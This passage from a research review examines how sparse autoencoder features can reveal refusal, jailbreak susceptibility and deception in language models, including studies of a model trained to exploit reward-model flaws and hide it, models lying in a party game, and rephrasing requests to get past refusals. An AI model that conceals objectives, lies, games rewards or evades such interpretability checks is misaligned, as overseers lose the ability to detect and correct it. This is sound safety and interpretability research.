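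A relevant label also doesn't show whether a feature is more active on the responses that annotators preferred or on those they rejected. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material, yet the feature's score was +0.59, meaning it was more active on the preferred responses. This may be because good refusals often mention the harm being refused.

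The 32 features track something that matters for safety. Shi and colleagues used them to pick the 5% of training pairs that most strongly favored safe responses, swapped which response was marked as preferable, and trained a new reward model. For the smaller model, the safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while the score for ordinary chat rose slightly. Swapping a random 5% gave a safety score of 92.8. This is good evidence that the features can identify important training data, but it isn't a causal test of the features, because the researchers changed the data and not the features' activity.

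### Labelling errors when the target is rare

Even an accurate labeller produces mostly false alarms if few features are relevant. If $p$ is the true share of relevant features, $r$ the fraction of them that the labeller catches, and $f$ the fraction of irrelevant features that it wrongly flags, then the fraction of flagged features that are truly relevant is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

In an invented example, 0.1% of a catalogue of 65,536 features are relevant, which is about 66 features. The labeller catches 95% of them, or 62. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 65,470, or 655. About 9% of the 717 flagged features are therefore relevant. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of relevant features.

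| True share (invented) | Flagged | Real | Real among flagged | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 662 | 6 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 717 | 62 | 9% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1,271 | 623 | 49% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 3,736 | 3,113 | 83% | 5.7% |

The apparent share is almost the same whether one feature in 10,000 is relevant or one in 1,000. A published figure of about 1% from a labeller like this would therefore be very weak evidence about the true share. If the true share were 0.1%, the labeller could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,000 irrelevant features for at least half of the flagged features to be relevant.

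Nobody seems to have measured $f$ for safety labels. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings on 500 random features. The two ratings were identical for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points, but those figures don't show how often GPT-4o gave a 5 to a feature that people considered irrelevant.

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in the SPAR research program, checked automatic labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 SAE and judged 19 (38%) inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the text that activates the feature when its effect on the next word was a better description, three were hard to read, and two were wrong. One of the wrong labels mentioned short substrings, but the feature responded to tokens ending in "u". Most labelling errors would have nothing to do with safety, so a wrong label doesn't necessarily mean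 that a feature was mislabelled as safety-related.

A high automatic score doesn't establish that a label is accurate. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers label 27 features using steering and test prompts. When a language model used the labels to predict activations, the human labels scored 58% and the automatic ones 85%. The human labels included exceptions and weak activations, which apparently made them harder to apply. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also score highly without learning much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while holding the features' directions or firing patterns at or near random values. The features of these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

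A second check can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In the invented example, another labeller with the same error rates would leave 59 real features and about seven false ones. But two language models that read the same passages will often make the same mistakes. A safer second check uses different evidence, such as the effects of steering.

### Concepts without a feature of their own

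Even a perfect labeller could label only the features in the catalogue. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest catalogue. They also tested 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Concepts that appeared more often in the training data were more likely to have a feature.

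*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives a rough rule for how often a concept must appear in order to get its own feature. A concept had an even chance when it appeared slightly less than once per $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of live features. The 34-million-feature SAE had about 12 million live features, so it would probably lack a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Finding that concept would take a catalogue with around a billion live features. The rule may not hold for an idea like hiding a goal from an evaluator, which people express in many different words.

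Wider catalogues therefore help with rare concepts, as long as the added features don't die (stop activating). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that up to 90% of features die at large widths without countermeasures, but that with better training only 7% died in a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the effect of frequency on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Each SAE was given the same number of features. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The artificial features had random directions and occurred independently, so the percentages may not apply to language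 models. However, the bias toward common features matches what Templeton and colleagues found.

A reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent by combining one feature for large cities that aren't capitals with another for places in New York State. An auditor who searched for a "New York City" label would find nothing, and the same could happen to one who searched for a rare kind of deception.

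### Splitting and absorption

When a concept splits, several features each cover some of its cases. *A is for Absorption* gives a simple example from Gemma-2-2B, in which one feature fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with an uppercase "L". To detect such splits, the researchers trained a classifier on one feature, added a second, and checked whether accuracy rose sharply. It did for "L" but not for "N". Splitting gives an auditor more features to find, but each one still has a sensible label.

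Absorption is harder to notice, as when the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short". The same paper reproduces it with four artificial features, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one. The SAE's entry for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases.

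Combining the two features into one reduces the sparsity penalty. Suppose their directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and both features are present with strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$. One feature that points along the sum of the two directions incurs a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$, and reconstructs the activations just as well. If "deception" is the general concept and phishing emails are a specific case, reducing the penalty in this way could leave a deception feature inactive on phishing emails.

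The "starts with S" feature from Gemma-2-2B had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The "short" feature's direction matched the first-letter direction only about a fifth as well as the "starts with S" feature's did, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature made the model much less likely to name the right letter, but ablation had no significant effect after the researchers removed the first-letter component from the feature's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or sparsity was not enough to prevent it.

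*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which the general feature comes to mean "none of the more specific cases". *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word for a different outcome, in which an SAE keeps a shared feature for a family of concepts, such as fruit, and loses the separate ones for apples and pears. Its idealized model predicts that this becomes the cheaper code when the sparsity penalty exceeds

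$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

where $k$ is the number of specific concepts present at once and $\alpha$ is the size of the part that each doesn't share with the others. The formula follows if each active feature costs $\lambda$. Separate features then cost $k\lambda$, while a shared feature costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $k\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two concepts and about 0.31 for five. So a search for one specific kind of deception could fail because the SAE had kept only a general deception feature.

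Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent absorption. They nest smaller catalogues inside larger ones, and each catalogue is trained to rebuild the activations without the features outside it. A smaller catalogue has room mostly for general features, so these must rebuild the activations without the more specific ones. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes earlier tests on artificial hierarchies in which this method reduced absorption. But the method doesn't solve the problem of rare concepts. The Matryoshka SAE was one of the three types that recovered only 7% to 9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

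### Features that miss matching cases

Absorption is one reason a feature can fail to fire on text that fits its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these failures, whatever their cause. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. They didn't use labels, so a bad label couldn't cause a low score.

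In a Gemma 2 SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the texts did not explain these failures, since human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

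Most interpretable features therefore did well, but the test left out many features an auditor would care about. To be included, a feature needed at least 15 examples in two million tokens and had to keep firing when the researchers shortened the surrounding text. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features met both requirements. Rare features and features that depend on long passages were the most likely to be excluded, and features for deception could easily be both.

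Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline appeared in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared, including Matryoshka SAEs. A wider catalogue is more likely to have a feature for a rare concept, but on average its features detect their concepts less reliably.

Weng and colleagues found a similar failure among their safety features. Three features for adult websites were closely linked to how the model classified 20 real site addresses. They barely fired on onlyfans.com, although the model was highly confident it was an adult site. Either other features represented this information, or the SAE had not captured it.

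### What the reconstruction leaves out

Some of the activations belong to no feature at all. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how this remainder changes with the width $W$ of the catalogue. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features per token, the unexplained share of the variance followed

$$u(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

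The formula gives a remainder of 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. At a billion features, far more than in any of the SAEs tested, it would still give 19%. If the trend holds, adding features never brings the remainder below 18.6%. Larger SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

Part of what SAEs fail to reconstruct looks like features that a larger SAE could learn. Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error vector from the original activations with a linear formula. The other part, about 12% of the total variance, stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, and a new SAE trained on it produced less interpretable features. Both parts affected the model's predictions in proportion to their size. The experiments measured general next-word prediction, so they don't show how much a refusal or a lie depends on the error.

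The share of variance explained can also make a catalogue look far more complete than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that up to 99.9% of the variance in some models lies along a single direction. One SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The direction also distorts shortlists of important features, so that on average 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match when the researchers trained the SAE again. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterward raised the share of matching features to at least 73% in the affected models and cut the error on the rest of the activations by up to 34%.

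### SAEs trained on safety text

If general text contains too few examples of a concept, the SAE can be trained on text that contains more. Both counts at the start of this section come from SAEs trained partly or wholly on safety data, so their 0.2% and 5.7% are not estimates for a general catalogue, which would probably devote a smaller share of its features to these topics.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the extra training helps by repeating their experiments with an SAE trained only on general text. The safety-trained SAE was much better at picking out a few influential pairs. Swapping the labels on the 0.5% of pairs it selected lowered the smaller reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1, while using the general SAE's selection lowered it only to 91.1. When 5% of the pairs were swapped, the scores were close, at 71.8 with the safety-trained SAE and 73.8 with the general one.

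Attempts to improve the reward model by deleting the pairs with the lowest safety rankings gave less consistent results. After deleting 4% of the data, the safety score was 94.2 with the safety-trained SAE and 90.3 with the general one, which is worse than deleting nothing. At 8%, the general SAE did slightly better, with 93.5 against 92.9.

Another option is to keep the general SAE and train a small second one on whatever the first fails to reconstruct in safety-related text. The second SAE doesn't have to relearn common words and grammar, so more of its features can go to what the first one missed. As with any domain-specific SAE, the auditor must know which kinds of text to collect, and a flaw that nobody has thought of may not appear in that text.

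## How many features carry refusal

Researchers have gone further with refusal than with any other behavior in testing what a model's internal directions do, rather than only labeling them. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controlled whether it refused harmful requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work that complicated this finding. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

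Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also looked at refusals unrelated to harm, such as declining a question that is too vague to answer. They computed a direction for each of eleven sets of prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet steering with any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, in nearly the same proportions whichever direction was used. The directions differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Without the safety direction, the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities.

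A direction of this kind is not an entry in a feature catalogue, so "one direction" doesn't mean "one feature". Suppose an experimenter adds an amount $\delta_i$ of each feature in some set $S$. The result is

$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i\, d_i = x + v$$

The intervention adds a single vector $v$, whether $S$ contains one feature or five hundred. A finding that one direction controls refusal is therefore compatible with any number of features.

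For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked SAE features by how much more often they fired just before a refusal than just before a helpful answer, then averaged the directions of the top features. Steering with this average worked best with about ten features. Using fewer made it unstable, and using more added noise. Many of the features recurred across kinds of refusal, while a long tail of others was specific to particular styles.

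### Strengthening refusal with one feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini safer by amplifying a refusal feature. Their SAE had 24,576 features, with 32 active per token. To find candidates, they had the model refuse a request for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then amplified each in turn on a sample of 250 test prompts.

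Without steering, the model refused about 58% of the unsafe prompts. Steering one feature raised this to 97%, and steering another raised it to 84%. Six more raised it to between 64% and 71%, and the rest had little effect or lowered it. The researchers held the strongest feature's activity at 10 or 12 on every token.

| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | Held at 10 | Held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
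| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 56% | 43% | 33% |
| Safe requests refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83% | 70% | 36% |

The gain in robustness is large, especially for a feature found from a single prompt about one kind of harm, but the side effects are also large. At the higher setting, the model refused most safe requests in the main test set, and its mathematics score fell by more than half. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

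The drop in benchmark scores is harder to explain than the extra refusals. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it developed a strong preference for answer C, but O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which it refused a benchmark question. The SAE itself did not cause the drop, since running the model on unedited reconstructions left the scores almost unchanged.

One explanation is that refusal and ordinary reasoning share features. According to the paper's abstract, refusal features may be "more deeply entangled" with general capabilities than people had thought. But a control experiment weakens this explanation considerably: when the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy, the benchmark losses were similar and sometimes greater. In one answer, the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Much of the damage therefore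 seems to come from strong steering in general.

Superposition could cause this even without any shared function. If two features' directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1, adding 12 units of one shifts the activations by 1.2 units along the other. (All of these numbers except the 12 are invented.) A later layer that reads the second direction would then receive a false signal on every token, even if the first feature is normally inactive during arithmetic. Showing that refusal and arithmetic share a feature would require evidence that the feature is active on ordinary math problems and contributes to the answers. O'Brien and colleagues describe their observations as phenomenological and don't trace the cause.

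The loss in performance also depends heavily on how strongly the features are activated. Holding the two strongest refusal features at 4 cut the success rate of one kind of automated attack from 54% to 13%, while the MMLU score fell by only three points and the mathematics score rose slightly. Holding both at 12 reduced the mathematics score to 8%. A similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B raised the refusal rate for unsafe prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered the MMLU score from 68% to 59%, so the trade-off isn't unique to Phi-3 Mini.

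### Selecting features by what a jailbreak changes

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used jailbreaks to choose features for a defence. They took harmful requests in two versions, one plain and one embedded word for word in jailbreak text, and compared feature activity on the tokens that the two versions have in common. For pair $i$, with $T$ shared tokens, the difference is

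$$d^{(i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t^{(i)} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde z_t^{(i)}$$

where $z_t$ holds the feature activities in the plain version and $\tilde z_t$ those in the jailbreak version. Because the words are the same in both, any difference must come from the surrounding text.

The researchers dropped features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect formatting. Of the rest, they kept features with a statistically reliable shift in one direction and ranked them by the size of the typical shift relative to its spread. The defence pushes the top-ranked features back toward their activity in the plain version. It requires no labels or examples of the model's answers.

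Assogba and colleagues report that effective protection often took tens to hundreds of features, from catalogues of about 65,000 for Gemma-2-2B and about 131,000 for the other three models. They don't give one number per model, and there may not be one, because the defence can vary both the number of features and the strength of the push. A stronger push can partly make up for using fewer features. Protecting Llama-3.1-8B took few enough features for the researchers to inspect them by hand.

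The table gives safety scores (higher is safer) across twelve kinds of attack. For the two steering methods, it uses the safest setting at which general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency each fell by no more than ten points.

| Model | No defence | Steering selected features | Steering without an SAE | Safety reminder in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
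| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 |

Feature steering helped in all four models, but in Gemma-2-9B it was barely better than steering without an SAE, and in Llama a written reminder worked better and did no measurable damage. With no limit on the damage, feature steering reached scores of about 99, but fluency fell to 20 or less out of 100 and the output became gibberish.

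The results are still relevant to O'Brien and colleagues' puzzle. In three of the four models, general knowledge scores fell by no more than five points even at the strongest settings, and the main loss was in following instructions. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts did poorly because they steered only a handful of features. The choice of features also mattered, since Llama lost more performance for the same gain in safety when the researchers compared whole prompts instead of matching tokens, or ranked features by raw size of change.

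#### What the selected features respond to

Few of the 25 top-ranked Llama features have labels that an auditor would associate with refusal. The first responds to legal issues around free speech and assembly, which could plausibly relate to refusal. Assogba and colleagues found "no discernible pattern" in the second. The third is labelled as being about musicians, although many of its activating passages mention danger or harm. Others have labels about healthy drinks, Java classes, circles and the German word "aus". For four of the 25, the public database of labels had no activating text. An auditor who treated features that never fire on general text as dead might have discarded those four.

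All 25 features were less active in the jailbreak version, and 19 of them didn't fire at all. So the jailbreaks seem to work more by suppressing features that the plain request activates than by adding something.

Steering these features improved safety, and a search for words like "harm" or "refusal" would have missed nearly all of them. But the researchers steered them as a group, so some may not help the model refuse. The features also come from LlamaScope, and the conversion problem that Cho and colleagues suspected there could explain some of the odd labels.

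### Grammatical mood

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) give auditors a reason not to shorten a search by setting surface features aside. They took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and had a language model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms, varying the mood (command, question, statement and so on), tense and voice while keeping the meaning. They gave each version to each of 16 models ten times and counted a request as successful if at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

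Every model was less safe with at least one other form than with commands. In each model's worst form, the success rate was 15 (Tulu-3 70B) to 71 (Apertus 8B) percentage points higher than with commands. Larger models weren't reliably better.

The models still seemed to represent harmfulness when they refused less often. A simple classifier trained on activations from commands distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about 70% of the time, and it did about as well on the other forms. The classifier is weak, since chance is 50%, but its accuracy didn't drop along with the refusals. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

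Klerings and colleagues searched the first five layers after the embedding in Gemma-2-2B for features that could explain the difference. They used gradients to estimate how much each feature would strengthen the refusal direction, kept features that were more active on commands, and took the top 50 in each layer. From these they picked features whose labels concerned grammar or phrasing, and nine of those could move the refusal signal far enough in both directions. The labels include "how to" phrases, modal verbs, and infinitives.

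The strongest of the nine features has a label about imperative verbs and commands. The model had answered 97 of the harmful requests in the seven other forms, and amplifying this feature turned all 97 answers into refusals. Amplifying the other eight features turned 78% to 98% of them into refusals. Three random features, amplified by the same amounts, averaged 18%. This baseline matters for interpreting any steering result, because amplifying an irrelevant feature can still make the model refuse a borderline request.

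The imperative feature doesn't trigger refusal by itself. In one check, three models refused at most 1% of everyday commands. When the request was harmless but looked harmful, amplifying the feature made the model refuse in about 55% of the cases where it had been helpful. The feature isn't strictly necessary either, since lowering it left most refusals in place and led to a harmful answer in only 8% of cases. Klerings and colleagues compare the mechanism to a soft AND gate, in which signs of harm and the form of a command together push the model toward refusal.

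They trace the problem to training data. In the datasets used to train three families of open models to follow instructions, between 59% and 87% of the prompts they classified as commands or questions were commands. When they trained a model themselves with safety examples phrased only as commands, the worst form succeeded 85% of the time. Using the same kind of examples in varied grammar cut that rate to 8% and hardly changed general abilities, but the success rate for plain commands rose from 0% to 23%.

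#### Can an auditor set syntax aside?

Most of these nine features would probably fail Wang and colleagues' test for high-level features, which excludes features for local syntax and fixed phrases. An auditor who kept only features that pass would therefore discard some that can determine whether the model refuses.

The features may not be purely grammatical. Their labels were generated automatically, and a feature labeled as tracking imperative verbs might instead track the act of giving an instruction, which is closer to meaning. When the researchers repeated the search in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the features they reported had labels about instructions and guidance. Amplifying those features as well turned 97% to 98% of the harmful answers into refusals. However, the experiments on whole models don't depend on the labels, and they show that changing only the grammar can change the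 outcome.

The nine features also don't show how much of refusal is due to syntax. The researchers chose them for their grammatical labels and don't report how many features about harm or law scored as high on the same ranking. An auditor would do better to estimate a feature's effect before looking at what kind of feature it is.

### Few or many

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) decomposed a refusal direction in a small model using an SAE with 32,768 features, 50 active at a time. Several features made up the direction, but only one promoted the opening word that carried the causal effect. That feature promotes the word "as" in both English and Chinese. "Refusal" here seems to mean declining to answer a question the model might get wrong, so the result may not extend to refusals of harmful requests.

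*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counted parts of the model instead of SAE features. Between 28% and 48% of upstream components were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of refusal steering, and about half of the dimensions in the activation vector carried the signal. The paper calls this sparse, and it is compared with the whole network, but these are still large fractions.

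| What the count covers | Numerator and denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Feature that writes the opening word (*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*) | 1 of 32,768 in the catalogue | 0.003% |
| Features that raised refusals by at least 6 points (O'Brien and colleagues) | 8 of 24,576 in the catalogue | 0.03% |
| The same eight features | 8 of 52 active in one refusal | 15% |
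| A list of 100 features for a jailbreak defence (within the range Assogba and colleagues report) | 100 of about 65,000 or 131,000 | 0.15% or 0.08% |
| Components that reproduce most of the steering effect (*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*) | Share of upstream components | 28–48% |

In each of these examples, researchers controlled refusal with well under 1% of the catalogued features, though these make up a much larger share of the active features. The true number of features that control refusal is probably higher, because O'Brien and colleagues tested only 52 features from one refusal, and each of the other searches covered only one or a few layers. Many parts of the model also contribute to the decision to refuse.

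These results may fit together if many signals converge on a narrow output. Harmfulness, topic, grammar and the surrounding text could all contribute in earlier layers, and the model would then only have to select one of a few ways to start its answer. This is an inference from separate models and methods, since no single study has traced the whole path. If it is right, a few features near the output would be enough to detect or strengthen a refusal. They wouldn't explain why the model refused a command but answered the same request phrased as a question, because that difference would arise in earlier layers.

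## Features for deception, concealment and awareness of being tested

Deception is harder to observe than refusal, because the same sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a line of dialogue, depending on what the model represents as true and why it produced the sentence. Researchers have found features that activate differently on deceptive and honest answers, and a few that change a model's behavior when steered, but their experiments don't establish that any feature represents a model's own intent to mislead. The best causal evidence concerns features for fake or fictional content, which affect how some models behave when they seem to recognize a test.

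### What a deception feature might track

A feature labelled "deception" could respond to lying as a topic, to false statements, or to the model's own intent to mislead. Intent needs no claim about inner experience here. It means that the model represents one thing as true and gives a particular answer because the answer would lead the reader to believe something else. Some invented cases separate the three:

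| What the model is doing (invented) | Lying as a topic | False statement | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a novel about a con man | Active | Silent | Silent |
| Repeating a user's false claim in order to correct it | Silent | Active | Silent |
| Telling a buyer only the true facts that favor a bad car | Silent | Silent | Active |
| Telling a buyer that a crashed car has never had an accident | Silent | Active | Active |

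Feature labels usually come from passages that people wrote, so they identify topics reasonably well but are poor evidence of intent. To test for intent, an experimenter can keep the answer's wording the same and change the reason for it. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a cheap kettle is out of stock. In one run its records show none left, while in another they show twelve and its instructions include a bonus for selling a more expensive kettle. A feature that fires only when the records show twelve isn't responding to the answer's wording.

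The feature could still be responding to the bonus, or to the mismatch between the records and the answer. A run with the same bonus and a truthful answer would help rule out the bonus. A run in which the customer asks for an example of a false answer would help rule out the mismatch. If lowering the feature then made the chatbot report twelve kettles without changing its other answers, and changes of the same size in random directions did not, the case that the feature represents intent to deceive would be strong.

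Many experiments tell the model to lie, and a detector built from such prompts may detect only the instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) therefore uses some prompts that order the model to deceive and others that only give it an incentive to. It also separates fabrication from omission. The incentive prompts produced relatively few fabrications, so examples of this more realistic kind of lie are harder to collect.

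Detecting lies accurately doesn't show that a direction produces them. *Rift* (2026) reports a direction that separates lies from honest answers across model families with an AUC of 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 93% of the time. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the direction to eight honest answers produced nonsense, such as "Snowfall" in place of Everest. The test counted all eight as lies because it only checked that the correct word had disappeared. Subtracting the direction from deceptive answers restored the truth in none of eight cases. The test is tiny and uses one small model, but it shows how loose scoring can make a direction appear to cause lies.

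### Concealing and confessing answers

An independent researcher looked for signs of concealment in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model and hide that it does so. A public dataset for this model has 3,573 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one hides the objective and the other admits it. The researcher ran each answer through the model, averaged the layer-50 activations over the answer's tokens, and fed the average to a public SAE with 65,536 features. The researcher then used a t-test to compare each feature's activity on the two sets of answers.

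With that many tests, chance is a serious problem. At the usual 5% threshold, about 3,277 features would appear significant even if none really differed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests,

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

which keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. The researcher reports that 43 features passed, or 0.07% of the catalogue, and that these features were more active on the concealing answers. The test of relevance here is an activation difference, not an effect on behavior.

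The count of 43 needs checking, because one of the five features the researcher lists, feature 4028, has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, about six times the threshold. There are also fewer weaker results than expected. Only 54 features had p-values below 0.001, which leaves 11 besides the 43, while chance alone should produce about 66 out of 65,536, or about 33 if the researcher counted only increases. Probably many features were inactive on nearly every answer and so couldn't produce a small p-value. In that case the test effectively compared far fewer than 65,536 features, and the significant share of the active ones is higher than 0.07%.

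#### What the features respond to

The researcher read the answers that most activated two of the features. Feature 6725 fires on stock phrases in which an assistant calls itself an AI language model designed to help. Feature 53054 fires on polite deflection, where an answer praises the question and then moves to generalities. Both are plausible signs of evasion, but honest assistants use the same phrases.

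The researcher also repeated the comparison on the original Llama model, which had not been trained to conceal. The table shows the average activity on concealing answers minus the average on confessing ones.

| Feature | Trained model | Original model | p-value in trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6725, AI self-description | 0.0122 | 0.0015 | $5.3 \times 10^{-30}$ |
| 53054, polite deflection | 0.0398 | 0.0200 | $7.3 \times 10^{-10}$ |
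| 33404, no description | 0.0168 | about 0 | $5.4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 57634, no description | 0.0171 | 0.0283 | 0.0014 (fails the correction) |

Half of the difference for polite deflection also appears in a model not trained to conceal this objective, so that half must come from the text. Feature 33404 is the best candidate for something the training added.

Another control used about 57,000 examples that contrast exploiting the reward model with not exploiting it. The concealment features showed no difference (p above 0.5), which makes it less likely that they respond to the project's training data in general. A further control averaged activations over the whole conversation instead of the final answer, and the effect disappeared.

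The researcher concludes that the signal is localized to the answer. Dilution could also explain this result, since both versions of a conversation are identical until the final answer, and averaging over the shared part shrinks the difference. The choice of test may have made the difference even harder to detect. The write-up describes paired t-tests, but the published code runs a test for independent samples, which treats variation between conversations as noise.

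A more basic limitation is that the code gives the model only the answers, without the questions. The model reads a finished answer and never has to choose between hiding and admitting anything. The comparison can therefore show which features respond to text that conceals something, but not which ones lead a model to conceal. Averaging across tokens before applying the SAE could also hide features that fire on only a token or two. The researcher presents the results as correlational, and without steering or ablation the 43 features are only candidates.

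### Labelled features during a lie

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, started from feature labels and checked them against lies that the models themselves told. They adapted a party game in which the model secretly leads the minority faction and wins if the other players elect it. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, gives an invented history of earlier rounds, and has the other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but the newly elected president can pardon it. All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so the rates for individual models mean little, though Grok 3 lied in only two of its ten trials.

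DeLeeuw and colleagues searched a catalogue of about 16,000 Gemma 2 features for automatic labels that mention deception. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, as were features for political falsehoods and misinformation in the news. Only a feature for secrecy fired reliably. The same features were also mostly inactive on selected transcripts in which a trading agent hid its use of an insider tip. The researchers describe these patterns without giving firing rates.

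This would be expected if the features track lying as a topic, because a good lie about one's faction contains trustworthy-sounding phrases about openness and shared values, and nothing about deceit. The features' failure to activate is good evidence against using these labels as a lie detector, but it doesn't show that Gemma 2 has no feature for its own lies.

#### Steering them

The team then steered more than 100 hand-picked features in Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game with snails and slugs to avoid political associations. They report that turning down features labelled as deceptive did not stop the model from claiming to be a snail, though sometimes the wording of the lie changed or the output broke down entirely. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The comparison is a little unfair, since blocking one topic is easier than blocking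 every possible way of misleading someone.

The paper's appendix lists three exceptions:

- Fully suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie, but badly damaged the model's coherence.
- Maximizing a feature for "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Maximizing a feature for people falling for trickery could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

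The confessions came from a feature that a search for deception features would have missed, and one whose label suggests it relates to grammar. The trickery feature resembles the secrecy feature that made Claude 3 Sonnet plan to lie.

Suppressing the features may have failed to stop the lies for reasons other than bad labels. Several features may produce the same behavior, so suppressing one changes little. The model may also have lied because the prompt told it to win the game by any means, and suppressing a deception feature would not remove that instruction.

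*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports a contrary result using a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what part of a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. The model had a secret key, and an answer counted as deceptive if it did not reveal the key. The experimenters added or subtracted five times a feature's original activity and kept the feature if the answer flipped. Repeating this over many prompts gave 112 features.

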